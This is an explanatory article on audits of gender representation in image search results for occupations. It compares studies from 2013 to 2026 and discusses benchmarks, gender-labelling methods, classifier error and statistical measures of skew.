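# Gender skew in image search results for occupations: what audits have found

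## What does it mean to say that results for an occupation are skewed?

When someone searches for images of an occupation, such as "nurse" or "chief executive", most of the results usually show people, and researchers can count how many look like women and how many look like men. They have done so since at least 2013, mostly on Google Images, and the proportions often differ from those among the people who do the job. In such a study, called an audit, researchers send chosen queries to a search engine from outside and measure what comes back. The counts matter because people use these pictures to illustrate articles and lessons, and the pictures may influence their idea of who does the work.

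Whether a page of results is skewed depends on what auditors count and what they compare the count with. Much of the confusion about audit results comes from leaving one or the other unstated.

### How image search works

In its guide for website owners, Google divides search into crawling, indexing and serving. During crawling, an automated program called Googlebot follows links from known pages to new ones and downloads their text, images and video. It misses a lot because site owners can block it and many pages require a login.

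Indexing means working out what a page or picture is about and storing that in a large database. For a photograph, Google relies heavily on the text of the page, the caption, and the alt text (a written description that the site's author attaches to a picture, partly for people who cannot see it), and gives a little weight to the file name. It also runs computer vision on the picture itself. In *Making visual content more useful in Search*, Edwards (2018), then director of engineering for Google Images, explained that software can assign concepts such as "feline" to a photograph of a tiger from the pixels alone.

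The text around a picture can determine which copy of it people see. According to Google's *1000 Words About Images* (2012), a post for website owners, an original in a gallery with very little text can lose its place to a copy on a page with more text.

When someone types a query, the engine searches the index for matches, scores them for relevance and displays them in order, a process called serving. Google says it uses hundreds of factors, including the user's location, language and device. Edwards described a year of changes to image search that gave more weight to authoritative web pages, recently updated pages, and pages where the image is central and near the top. The weights also depend on the query. Google gives freshness more weight in a search about current news than in a search for a definition.

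The pictures come from publishers of all sizes, which Google's 2012 post lists as bloggers, media outlets and stock photo sites. A page of results for "scientist" is therefore a ranked selection of pictures that those publishers chose to post and that the search engine matched to the word through text or pixels. It is not a sample of scientists, and Google does not present it as one in any of these documents. Results for the same word also vary by search engine, place and date, so a figure from an audit applies only to the engine, place and date it covered.

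### Three kinds of skew

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson compared Google image results from July 2013 with US employment figures. They looked for three kinds of distortion, two in the numbers of women and men and one in how the pictures depict them.

Under-representation means that, averaged over occupations, women make up a smaller share of the people pictured in the results than of the workforce. Stereotype exaggeration means that the results over-represent whichever gender already holds most of the jobs. If men hold 75% of the jobs in an occupation, exaggeration would mean that more than 75% of the people pictured are men. In an occupation where women hold most of the jobs, it would mean that women are over-represented.

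The two distortions are easy to confuse because they look the same in a male-dominated job. The hypothetical figures below show women's share of the results under each distortion and under both together.

| Women in the job | Under-representation alone | Exaggeration alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 85% | 95% | 90% |

Suppose under-representation lowers women's share of the image results by five percentage points in every occupation. Exaggeration raises their share in mostly female occupations, lowers it in mostly male ones and leaves balanced ones unchanged, so it cancels out in the average. If exaggeration adds five points for a job that is 90% women, the two distortions offset each other, and an audit of that job alone would find no skew. Researchers therefore need many occupations, spread across the whole range, to separate the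 two.

Portrayal covers how old and how competent the people in the pictures look, whether the pictures sexualise them, and whether they show a face or a body. Kay and colleagues cite a campaign in which the stock agency Getty Images and the Lean In Foundation argued that existing stock photos supported stereotypes of working women as sidelined, sexualised or in supporting roles. Adding more such photos to a page of results could correct the share of women without improving how they are portrayed.

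### Skewed compared with what?

All three kinds of skew are comparisons, and audits usually compare the counts with the national workforce. In the United States, the workforce figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which estimates the share of women in each occupation from a household survey. Kay and colleagues treated these estimates as their "gold standard". The estimates are appealing because the Bureau publishes them every year and they give "accurate" a plain meaning.

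The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures used as a benchmark are less reliable for small occupations. The Bureau's 2025 table gives no share of women for occupations with fewer than 50,000 people, which leaves out actors, economists and fashion designers. Figures for somewhat larger occupations can vary widely. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), an audit of AI-generated images, puts women at 34% of judges based on the 2023 averages, while the Bureau's 2025 figure for judges, magistrates and other judicial workers is 50.5%. That group has only 57,000 people, and most of the difference is probably survey noise or a mismatch in categories. The benchmark is also national, while a search engine serves many countries and draws its pictures from all over the web.

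The main alternative to the workforce as a benchmark is an equal split, which requires no survey data but can lead to a very different conclusion. Women were 87.3% of registered nurses in 2025, so a page of results for "nurse" with 87 women in 100 pictures matches the workforce almost exactly but is 37 points from parity.

The two standards can give opposite answers about which gender is underrepresented. Gandhi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, collected 1,000 pictures of eye doctors from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo in September 2024. Men made up 64% of them, compared with 71% of ophthalmologists in Canada and 73% in the United States. Women were therefore overrepresented relative to the profession but underrepresented relative to parity. Gandhi and colleagues argue that pictures meant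 to portray the profession as it is should match the workforce, while pictures that shape who feels they belong in it should be closer to parity. This doesn't settle which mix a search engine should show, since the same results page serves both uses.

One could instead compare the results with the pictures available on the web, which would isolate any skew the search engine adds. Kay and colleagues point out that an unbiased engine that indexes biased material will return results with the same biases. Its results would reflect the web accurately but still be skewed relative to the workforce. The mix of pictures on the web is hard to measure, though, because nobody outside the company has a list of every picture of a plumber that the engine could have shown.

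The last possible benchmark is what users expect, which matters to search companies because they want people to find the results relevant. The US participants whom Kay and colleagues recruited online estimated the gender split of occupations fairly accurately, and their estimates accounted for 72% of the variation in the real shares. But they also rated results more highly when the people in them matched the stereotype for the occupation. A page tuned to those ratings would probably lean further towards the majority gender than the workforce does, and would still count as good by this standard.

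### Scientists and painters

Using the workforce as the benchmark also requires matching each search term to the occupations the Bureau counts. These are the Bureau's 2025 averages for the occupations that "scientist" and "painter" might mean.

| Bureau's title | People employed | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Life, physical, and social science occupations (whole group) | 1,858,000 | 49.4% |
| Astronomers and physicists | 24,000 | no figure |
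| Chemists and materials scientists | 106,000 | 31.1% |
| Biological scientists | 100,000 | 47.8% |
| Medical scientists | 102,000 | 55.6% |
| Other psychologists (not clinical, counseling or school) | 152,000 | 71.3% |
| Artists and related workers | 302,000 | 59.9% |
| Painters and paperhangers | 485,000 | 11.1% |
| Painting workers (in production) | 173,000 | 8.9% |

No occupation in the table is called simply "scientist". Gupta and Brown used the whole science group, which was 48% women in 2023, and warned that the share varies widely within it. By their figures, women are about 20% of physicists, 50% of biologists and 75% of psychologists. The group also includes laboratory technicians and urban planners, whom few people would call scientists. In the five occupations that have "scientists" in their title and a published share of women, about 44% of the 733,000 workers are women.

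Suppose that 44 of the first 100 pictures for "scientist" show women. That matches women's share of the narrower set and is about five points below their share of the whole group. It is 13 points above their share in chemistry and 27 points below their share in psychology. All four comparisons use the same correct count and differ only in the group it is compared with.

The idea of stereotype exaggeration is also hard to apply to "scientist." Gupta and Brown list scientists among their historically male-skewed occupations, yet their benchmark for the occupation is close to half women. If the stereotype is defined by the workforce majority, there is almost nothing to exaggerate, and a page full of men would count mainly as under-representation of women, even though it closely fits the old stereotype of scientists as men.

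"Painter" is worse, because the word covers two unrelated jobs. Women are 59.9% of artists and 11.1% of the people who paint and paper houses. A page with 11 women in 100 pictures is accurate if the pictures show decorators and 49 points short if they show artists. Pooling the two occupations gives about 30%, which describes neither. The sensible benchmark depends on what is actually on the page. If 80 of the 100 pictures show artists and 20 show decorators, an accurate page has about 50 women; reverse the mix and it has about 21. So someone has to sort the pictures by trade before counting anybody's gender. (Even then the artists' figure covers more than people who paint.)

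Kay and colleagues left out jobs that people usually name with a gendered word, such as "tailor" and "seamstress". They also dropped titles that bundle several jobs together and titles with no obvious search term. Where a title needed some interpretation, all three researchers had to agree on the search term. This left 96 occupations, before further cuts for pictures that were hard to label. Their method avoids ambiguous search terms, but it can't show whether results for the excluded words are skewed.

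Gupta and Brown kept the search term "cleaner" and averaged janitors (about 29% women) with maids and housekeepers (about 89%) to get 46%. The same average on the 2025 figures, weighted by employment, is about 55%, so the benchmark changes by nine points even if the image results stay the same.

### Perceived gender

Audits count perceived gender, the gender that a viewer or a piece of software assigns from appearance, because image search results don't record how the people pictured identify. Kay and colleagues had three online workers label each picture. In the ophthalmology study, two team members reviewed every image independently, and a third settled disagreements. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a face-analysis program. Both 2026 papers state that the label may differ from the person's own identity.

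Nearly all of these studies sort people into women and men only. Kay and colleagues explain that they used two categories because the Bureau of Labor Statistics data does, though their labels also included an option to mark a person's gender as unknown. There would be no benchmark to compare a third category with, and viewers can't reliably tell from a picture that someone is non-binary. Non-binary people are therefore counted as whichever gender their appearance suggests to a stranger.

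Perceived gender is arguably the right measure for studying what people take away from a results page, since users also have only appearance to go on. It is less comparable with the workforce benchmark, which rests on survey answers about real people. The difference will usually be small, but when a picture gives few clues, labellers can rely on their expectations instead. Most of the 2013 results for "firefighter" were dark silhouettes in uniform, and some of the workers labelling the images frequently marked them as men.

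## How is an audit carried out, and how far can its numbers be trusted?

To audit image search results, researchers choose search terms, collect the results, discard pictures they can't use, label the gender of the people in the rest, and compare the percentage of each gender with a benchmark. Some of these choices can shift the percentages by several points, and different teams have made them differently.

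### Choosing the search terms

Audits of occupations usually start from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' list of job titles, because a search term that matches no title has no benchmark. Some titles are easy to turn into search terms. For example, Kay and colleagues searched for "police officer" to represent "Police and sheriff's patrol officers".

Other job titles have to be adapted or dropped before an audit can use them. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) began with the Bureau's 2017 list. Pew removed jobs with no published share of women and jobs with fewer than 100,000 workers. It also split composite titles such as "models and demonstrators" into separate searches, even though the Bureau's figure covers both jobs together. A search for the technical title "eligibility interviewers, government programs" returned pictures from the few specialised websites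 that use that exact phrase, so Pew dropped any title that Americans searched for less often than "childcare worker". The remaining list leans towards jobs that people look up, which suits a study of what users see but leaves out obscure occupations.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, instead searched for all 3,495 kinds of people listed in WordNet, a database of English words. These include "neighbour" and "friend" as well as "physicist". They could match only 685 of the terms to the Bureau's occupations, so about four in five have no workforce benchmark.

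### Collecting the results

Two people who search for the same word may get different pictures. In *Representativeness and face-ism*, Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022) attribute this to personalisation (the engine adapts to the user's location, browsing history or profile), randomisation (results differ for no visible reason under identical conditions) and changes over time.

To control for these, they ran 240 automated browsers, which sent each query at the same moment from London, Ohio and northern California. Half used Firefox and half Chrome, and all cleared their history before every search. Ten browsers ran each combination of engine, location and browser type, and they collected the data twice, on 12 and 17 March 2021. Browser, location and date made no significant difference to the results. That is reassuring, but the test covered only locations in Britain and the United States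 and two dates five days apart, and it used queries like "person" and "intelligent person", not occupations.

Other teams use simpler versions of the same routine. Guilbeault and colleagues searched from new Google accounts on servers in New York, then repeated the collection from Amsterdam, Bangalore, Frankfurt, Singapore and Toronto and found the same pattern. *Invisible in Search?* (2025), an audit of pictures of Holocaust victims, collected the top 50 Google results from 35 locations through a virtual private network, which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else. Before each search, the researchers checked that the network gave an address in the right country.

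A clean browser makes an audit repeatable, but most people don't search with one. *From authority to similarity* (Pearce et al., 2026) notes that Google's rankings now depend more on user clicks and personalisation, which makes them harder to study from outside. *Perceptions in Pixels* (Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier work found user profiles had only a limited effect on Google's text results, and that nobody knows whether the same is true for images.

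Auditors also have to decide how many results to count. Kay and colleagues counted the top 100. Gleason and colleagues labelled only the top 15, because eye-tracking studies of five-column pages found that people look mostly at the first three rows. A short list is closer to what users notice but gives a noisier percentage. Filters also affect which images are counted. Pew Research Center used Google's "photo" setting, which removes clip art and cartoons, so its results differ from what a user sees by default.

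### Discarding pictures and whole occupations

Many results show no worker at all. Kay and colleagues' search for "dishwasher" returned mostly machines, and every picture that Pew Research Center collected for the German word "Barmixer" was of a cocktail shaker. Other results show several people, only one of whom does the job.

Kay and colleagues dropped occupations such as hairdresser, where an image may show both a worker and a client. They did not ask labellers to pick out the worker, because a labeller who expects hairdressers to be women would tend to pick the woman, and the audit would then measure the labeller's stereotype. They also dropped terms whose results showed too few people and terms that double as surnames, such as "baker". These cuts reduced the list from 96 occupations to 45.

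Pew Research Center discarded a similar proportion of its search terms. Its researchers reviewed the results for 239 terms and kept the 44% (about 105) for which more than half of the pictures showed only people doing the job. For another 31%, most pictures had no face or showed the wrong people. Most pictures for "physical therapist", for example, showed patients. For a further 23%, the results mixed workers with other people, such as preschool teachers with their pupils. The remaining 2% were ambiguous.

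The losses are concentrated in jobs that people do face to face with clients, patients or children, and women hold most of the jobs in several of these, including hairdressing and preschool teaching. Kay and colleagues checked whether their cuts had distorted the sample by comparing the workforce gender shares of their 45 occupations with those of all 535 in the Bureau's data, and found no significant difference (p = 0.77). The surviving jobs therefore cover roughly the same range, from mostly male to mostly female, but the pictures for the missing jobs may have been skewed to a different degree.

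Audits that label faces discard some images. Guilbeault and colleagues removed the 18% of images in which their labellers saw no human face. Ulloa and colleagues excluded 17% for having no face and another 14% for having more than one. If welding masks and visors hide men's faces more often than women's, removing images without a visible face raises women's share of the rest.

### How reliable are the gender labels?

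Audits usually show each picture to three paid online workers and take the majority answer. Kay and colleagues dropped any search term for which fewer than 80% of the images got a majority label. This excluded "baker" and "firefighter", for which only 64% of the images got a majority label because of the silhouettes.

Simple agreement looks better than it is, since two people who guess between two labels will agree half the time. Researchers therefore often report a chance-corrected coefficient:

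(A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Versions of the coefficient differ in how they estimate C. Gleason and colleagues report a high Fleiss' kappa for perceived gender, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.85. They had at least two workers label each person, and they used only pictures with visible faces to get good agreement, so the figure does not cover pictures without visible faces, which are harder to label.

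Guilbeault and colleagues' figures are harder to interpret because two of them are inconsistent. Three labellers classified each face and agreed unanimously on 91% of images, yet the paper reports a chance-corrected agreement (Gwet's AC1) of only 0.48. When three people choose between two labels and disagree, they split two to one, so one of the three possible pairs still agrees. With unanimous labels on 91% of images, the average agreement between pairs is therefore 0.91 + 0.09/3 = 0.94. With two labels, Gwet's method never puts chance agreement above 0.5, so the coefficient should be at least (0.94 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.88. Conversely, a coefficient of 0.48 would mean unanimous labels on at most about 61% of images.

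The two figures may come from different stages of the work. The team threw out the answers of labellers who failed an attention check, set aside the 2% of answers that were "non-binary", and collected new labels to replace them. It is safer not to quote either number alone as the reliability of the 2020 data. The labels do have some independent support, because the main results held when the team controlled for the rate of agreement, and also in a separate set of celebrity pictures where it knew each person's self-identified gender.

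#### Software labels

Software can label far more pictures than people can, but it makes more mistakes on search results than on tidy test photographs. In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (2022), Feng and Shah tested five ready-made classifiers: Amazon Rekognition, Luxand, Face++, Microsoft Azure and DeepFace. They took the top 200 Google images for each of ten occupations, with and without "United States" added to the query, and had three online workers label every picture. They then compared the share of women in each classifier's labels with the share in the workers' labels.

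Rekognition was the only acceptable program, and only for queries where it found faces in more than half of the pictures. Its normalised error for those queries was below 15%. If that means 15% of the human labellers' figure, Rekognition could put a page that people judged to be 40% women anywhere from 34% to 46%. Feng and Shah used Rekognition for those queries and went back to human labellers for the rest. Gupta and Brown later used DeepFace, which Feng and Shah had rejected, on AI-generated pictures, where faces may be easier to read than in search results.

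Their test compares totals, so a woman mistaken for a man can cancel out a man mistaken for a woman. Ulloa and colleagues had a research assistant check every unique image, and found that Rekognition was right about 92% of the faces it had labelled as women and 94% of those it had labelled as men. The team then corrected the errors by hand. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019), which compared occupational pictures on several platforms, estimated the error indirectly by searching for "woman" and "man" and counting how often the software gave the wrong gender. On Twitter, women's share of the pictures of librarians was 9.5 percentage points below their share of the profession, and correcting for the error gave a range of 8.5 to 11 points. The method assumes that the software is as accurate on pictures of librarians as on pictures that people have tagged "woman".

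Pew Research Center trained its own classifier, which was right 95% of the time on test images from the same collections as its training data, but only 88% of the time on a sample of faces labelled by hand. The 88% figure covers only the 924 of 996 faces on which three human labellers agreed, and the other 72 were presumably harder to classify.

The published accuracy figures imply that the classifier mistook roughly 17% of the women in the hand-labelled sample for men and 10% of the men for women. Errors like these change the measured share of women in a predictable way:

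measured share = p × (1 − e_w) + (1 − p) × e_m

In this formula, p is the true share of women in the pictures, e_w is the rate at which the software takes women for men, and e_m is the rate at which it takes men for women. If Pew's rates applied to every occupation, a page with 5% women would appear to have about 14%, and a page with 90% women would appear to have about 76%. If both error rates were 5%, the first page would still appear to have 9.5%. Classifier errors therefore make lopsided results look more balanced, which would hide stereotype exaggeration. They can also create or hide under-representation when the software makes one mistake more often than the other.

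### Turning counts into measures

Suppose an auditor searches for "scientist", finds 5 women in the first 20 usable pictures, and compares them with the 48% of women in the whole US science group in 2023. Women's share of the results, p, is 0.25 and the benchmark, q, is 0.48. The measures that auditors commonly use give these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in shares | 0.25 − 0.48 | −23 points |
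| Odds ratio | (0.25/0.75) / (0.48/0.52) | 0.36 |
| Difference in log-odds | ln(0.36) | −1.02 |
| Scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men) | 1 − 2 × 0.25, against 1 − 2 × 0.48 | 0.50, against 0.04 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.48 × ln(0.48/0.25) + 0.52 × ln(0.52/0.75) | 0.12 |

The **difference in shares** is the easiest measure to read, but it is the same five percentage points whether women's share falls from 50% in the workforce to 45% in the results or from 10% to 5%. The **odds ratio** separates these cases. It divides the number of women per man in the results by the number of women per man in the workforce, so 1 means a match. It is 0.82 for the first fall and 0.47 for the second, because the second halves a small minority. Its logarithm, the difference in log-odds, is zero when the results match the workforce and negative when women are under-represented.

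Guilbeault and colleagues use the scale from −1 to 1. A gap on this scale is twice the gap in shares, so a difference of 0.10 is five percentage points, not ten.

**Regression** combines many occupations and so separates under-representation from exaggeration. A convenient form is

logit(p) = a + b × logit(q), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Each occupation contributes one pair of values, one for its workforce and one for its image results. If the results match the workforce for every occupation, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. Because the logit of 50% is zero, a is the log-odds that a person pictured in the results for an evenly split job is a woman. A negative a means women are under-represented in those results. A slope above 1 means the results exaggerate the workforce's gender skew. With a = 0 and b = 1.2, women would make up 21% of the people pictured for a job that is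 25% women, and 79% for a job that is 75% women.

Kay and colleagues fitted this model and a second one that uses q in place of logit(q). They wrote that only the second could capture the pull towards the extremes, and treated its slightly better fit (p = 0.06) as some evidence of exaggeration. But the first model also produces this pull when its slope is above 1, so comparing the fits is a weak test of exaggeration. Checking whether that slope is above 1 would be more direct.

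The paper's intercept was −0.26, an odds ratio of 0.77. For a job in which half the workers are women, this means women make up an estimated 43.5% of the people pictured, with a 95% confidence interval of 38.9% to 48.2%. The paper rounds the estimate to "about 45%", the figure other writers usually repeat.

The **Kullback-Leibler divergence** measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the results match the benchmark and grows as they move apart, but it has no sign, so it does not show which gender is over-represented. Feng and Shah calculate it for the first picture, then the first two, then the first three, and so on to the end of the list, and average the values:

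d = (1/N) × Σ D(T ‖ P_k), for k from 1 to N

T is the benchmark mix, P_k is the mix in the first k pictures, and D(T ‖ P_k) is the calculation in the last row of the table. Early pictures count in nearly every term, so the average depends heavily on the order of the pictures. On artificial lists of 200 pictures, half of them showing women, Feng and Shah's average was 0.066 when the women were spread through the list and 2.046 when they all came first or all came last.

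The measure becomes infinite at the first picture, because a single picture shows only one gender and the count of zero for the other ends up in the denominator. Feng and Shah's averages are finite, so they must have dealt with this, but they do not state how. One common remedy is to add one imaginary woman and one imaginary man to each count. This makes the average for the invented example about 0.11 if women fill every fourth place and about 0.38 if all five come at the end, even though the auditor would report 25% women in both cases. Averages from two papers are comparable only if both handled the zeros in the same way.

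### How much could be chance?

When an audit counts only a few pictures, chance can shift the share of women considerably. For 5 women in 20 pictures, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, runs from about 11% to 47%, so the 48% benchmark is only just outside it. For 25 women in 100 pictures, the share is the same but the interval narrows to about 18% to 34%, and chance becomes a poor explanation for the gap from the benchmark.

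The confidence interval assumes that the pictures are independent random draws from a larger pool, but ranked results are not. The same photograph can appear several times, and one stock agency can supply many similar ones. Gleason and colleagues avoid part of this problem by removing near-duplicates and computing their intervals with the query, rather than the picture, as the unit. An audit of 45 occupations with 100 pictures each then has closer to 45 observations than 4,500.

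### Why audits are hard to compare

Differences in method add up across the audits:

| Audit | Images collected | Top k | Who labelled gender | What they labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | July 2013 | 100 | Three online workers | Whole picture |
| Pew Research Center | By 2018 | 100 | Its own classifier | Cropped faces |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | August 2020 | 100 | Three online workers | Cropped faces |
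| Ulloa and colleagues | March 2021 | 100 | Rekognition, with corrections | Pictures with one face |
| Feng and Shah | No date given | 200 | Rekognition or three online workers | Whole picture |
| Gleason and colleagues | August 2022 | 15 | At least two online workers | Up to three people per picture |

Cropping changes what an audit counts. Guilbeault and colleagues used software to cut each face out of its picture with very little background, so that labellers did not have to decide which person to look at. This keeps a uniform or toolbox from swaying the labeller, but it also removes the evidence of who is working, so a patient's face counts as much as the nurse's. The team repeated its analysis with uncropped pictures and reached the same main findings. That supports the overall pattern more than the figure for any one occupation whose workers usually appear with other people.

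Results also change over time, but an average over many queries can be stable even when the results for a single name or job change a lot. In *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025), an audit of searches for candidates before the 2023 Swiss federal elections, women made up 38.7% of the people pictured in the first round of collection and 39.1% in the second.

The clearest comparisons over time come from repeating an earlier audit, but they depend on getting the dates right. *An Image of Society* (2021) repeated Kay and colleagues' study. Its abstract says the earlier data were collected in 2015, the year Kay and colleagues published, but the images date from July 2013. The gap between the two sets of images is therefore closer to seven years than five, and the workforce benchmark also changed in that time.

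## Do women appear as often as they do the job?

Women appear slightly less often than they do the job. For a job that women and men hold in equal numbers, the audits that estimated the figure found that women made up 42% to 44% of the people pictured. The shortfall was mainly in mostly male jobs in 2013, but mainly in mostly female ones by 2018. The few audits of images from after 2020 are too narrow or too coarse to give comparable estimates.

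### Images from 2013

Kay and colleagues downloaded their images on 26–29 July 2013 and compared the share of women in them, for the 45 occupations left after exclusions, with the Bureau of Labor Statistics averages for 2012. They estimated that women would make up 43.5% of the images for an evenly split job, a figure usually quoted as "about 45%". The shortfall from 50% is statistically significant, and their second regression model gave a similar result.

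Their evidence for exaggeration is weaker because it rests on a small difference in fit between their two models (p = 0.06). If both effects are real, they add up in mostly male jobs, where men's share of the results was even larger than their share of the workforce. In mostly female jobs they cancel out, and women's share of the results was about the same as their share of the workforce. Kay and colleagues call both effects slight.

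In this audit's best-known finding, women made up 11% of the top 100 results for "CEO" and 27% of US chief executives, according to a University of Washington press release (Langston, 2015). Langston also wrote that only a few jobs had a significant shortfall, so "CEO" is an extreme case. Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*, attribute figures of 10% and 28% to Kay and colleagues, but those numbers match Pew Research Center's results for 2018.

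The result for chief executives also depends on the benchmark. Pew Research Center notes that women ran 4.8% of Fortune 500 companies, while the Bureau's much broader category was 28% women. A results page with 10% women would be 18 points below the Bureau's figure but about twice the Fortune 500 share. The fairer comparison depends on whether the page mostly shows well-known heads of large companies or models posing as executives in stock photos.

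### Images from 2018

Pew collected its images between 7 July and 13 September 2018, using US-based searches in English, and compared 105 jobs with the Bureau's 2017 figures. Men made up 60% of the people in the results and 54% of the workforce, so women's share of the images was six points below their share of the workforce. The 54% matches a plain average of the 105 rows in Pew's table, so the comparison gives a small occupation as much weight as a large one, although Pew describes the figure as men's share of everyone employed in these jobs.

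Women's share of the pictures fell below their share of the workforce in 57% of the jobs and exceeded it in 42%. Only 16% of the jobs came within five points either way. The ten worst jobs had an average shortfall of 33 points, against 12 points for the other 50 jobs where women fell short. These are some of the individual results:

| Search term | Women in the job | Women in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
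| Bill collector | 71.3% | 19.5% |
| Nurse practitioner | 92.2% | 64.0% |
| Clinical laboratory technician | 69.3% | 45.8% |
| Chief executive | 28.0% | 10.2% |
| Medical scientist | 52.1% | 36.6% |
| Pharmacist | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Chemist | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| Electrical engineer | 12.3% | 27.1% |
| Mechanic | 2.4% | 24.2% |
| Singer | 37.7% | 61.7% |

Image searches under-represented women in some science and engineering jobs and over-represented them in others. Women's share of the images was 15 percentage points below their share of the workforce for medical scientists and 23 points below it for clinical laboratory technicians, but above it for chemists and electrical engineers.

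Some of the gaps come from the benchmark. Because Pew split the Bureau's composite titles into separate searches, "singer" and "musician" share one workforce figure of 37.7% women. The pictures were 62% women for "singer" and 29% for "musician", so the first search seems to over-represent women and the second to under-represent them, but nobody knows the true share for either job. "Reporter", "correspondent" and "news analyst" also share a benchmark, 55.3%, as do "restaurant host" and "restaurant hostess", although "hostess" almost always means a woman. Other gaps probably come from pictures that include people who don't do the job. The results for "interviewer" were exactly half women, as one might expect if many of the pictures showed job interviews and the software counted the candidates too.

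#### Do women appear lower on the page?

Pew reported that the first woman appeared at position 3.7 on average and the first man at position 2.0. Most of this difference arises because the results include fewer women, though others cite it as a separate bias in the ranking. If 10 of 100 pictures show women and the order is random, the first woman appears at about position 9 on average and the first man at about position 1.

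By the same calculation, across Pew's 105 jobs, the first woman would appear by chance at about position 3.2 on average and the first man at 2.0. Google's ordering therefore put the first woman roughly half a position later than chance would. The calculation is rough because it treats every picture as showing exactly one person, but it is close for one of Pew's own examples. The first woman in the results for "head cook" was fifth, and the position expected by chance is between fourth and fifth. For "engineering technician" she was 11th, while the expected position is about sixth.

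### Why did Pew and Kay disagree about lopsided jobs?

Pew counted a job as lopsided if at least 80% of its workers were of one gender, and applied the same rule to the pictures on each results page. By that rule, 38% of the jobs were lopsided but only 21% of the results pages were. Kay and colleagues, however, had found that results pages were slightly more lopsided than the jobs.

In Pew's table, pages showing mostly women were much rarer than jobs held mostly by women. Of the 40 lopsided jobs, 21 were mostly male and 19 mostly female. Of the 22 lopsided pages, 19 showed mostly men and only three showed mostly women ("model", "dietitian" and "receptionist").

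Errors in Pew's gender classifier could produce much of this. It labelled about 17% of women as men and 10% of men as women, which pulls the results for every page towards the middle. Correcting for these errors means subtracting 0.10 from the measured share of women and dividing the result by 0.73 (1 − 0.17 − 0.10). The table below groups Pew's jobs by their workforce and applies this correction to each group's average.

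| Jobs | Number | Women in the job | Women in the pictures, as measured | Women in the pictures, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80% men | 21 | 11% | 20% | 14% |
| In between | 65 | 45% | 39% | 40% |
| More than 80% women | 19 | 88% | 67% | 78% |
| All | 105 | 46% | 40% | 42% |

With the correction applied to each job, 41 of the 105 pages (39%) would be lopsided, almost the same as the 38% of jobs that are lopsided. Classifier errors alone could therefore account for Pew's finding that image results are more diverse than the workforce.

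The correction is probably too large. It would put women at less than 1% of the pictures for "chief executive" and below zero for "plumber", so the software must have made mistakes less often on some pages than on the hand-labelled sample. The true share of lopsided pages in 2018 was probably between 21% and 39%.

Even after the full correction, women are underrepresented by ten points in images of the most female jobs, and the results show no sign of the exaggeration that Kay and colleagues reported. The choice of pictures may explain part of the remaining gap. Kay and colleagues dropped occupations whose pictures often mixed women and men, whereas Pew's looser rule allowed some group pictures, and Pew counted each face in them separately. If a quarter of the faces on the pages for mostly female jobs belonged to patients, clients or colleagues, and half of those were women, the remaining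 gap would nearly disappear.

Labelling could also have pushed Kay and colleagues' results the other way, because their labellers saw the whole picture, including uniforms and toolboxes. The team dropped pictures without a majority label, and it is hard to say how much of this effect remained afterwards.

The other possible explanation, that results changed in the five years between the two audits, is harder to rule out. The share of women in results for chief executives barely changed, from 11% for "CEO" in 2013 to 10% for "chief executive" in 2018. But those figures come from different search terms and labelling methods, and one job can't settle the question. Repeating the 2013 searches with human labellers would be a better test.

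### Repeating the 2013 searches

In December 2019, Celis and Keswani searched Google for Kay and colleagues' original 96 terms and collected the top 100 results for each. Three US workers labelled the gender and skin tone of the main person in each picture, and about 61% of the pictures received a gender label. Women's share of the results had risen from 37% to 45%.

They also counted anti-stereotypical images, which show a person whose gender is in the minority in that occupation, such as a male nurse. Their share rose from 21% to 30% (the paper's introduction gives 22% for the earlier year). Both pairs of figures are raw shares of the pictures and do not measure the distance from the workforce, so the rise from 37% to 45% doesn't mean that a gap of 13 points shrank to five.

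The two averages together do reveal where the change happened. By the Bureau's figures, 52 of the 96 occupations were mostly male and 44 mostly female. Let m be women's share of the pictures in the mostly male jobs, and f their share in the mostly female ones. If both published figures are simple averages over the occupations, then

(52m + 44f) / 96 = share of women

(52m + 44(1 − f)) / 96 = share of anti-stereotypical images

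Solving these for each year gives the following:

| Images collected | Women in pictures for mostly male jobs (m) | Women in pictures for mostly female jobs (f) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | about 11% | about 67% |
| December 2019 | about 27% | about 66% |

Nearly all of the increase therefore came from mostly male jobs, where women's share of the pictures more than doubled. The 2019 values are also close to those Pew found on Google in 2018, although the two audits used different search terms and labelling methods. In Pew's 60 mostly male jobs, women were 28% of the people pictured (24% after correction for classifier errors), and in its 45 mostly female jobs they were 57% (65% after correction).

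Celis and Keswani call 30% "still quite low", which is true if the aim is an even split, but it may not be low compared with the workforce. In Pew's 105 jobs, the minority gender makes up 26% of the workers on average. If the 96 jobs are similar, accurate results would contain about 26% anti-stereotypical images. The 2013 results fell short of that, which fits Kay and colleagues' finding of slight exaggeration, and the 2019 results exceeded it. So changes in the results over time probably explain part of the conflict between Kay and colleagues and Pew, and Pew's classifier explains another part.

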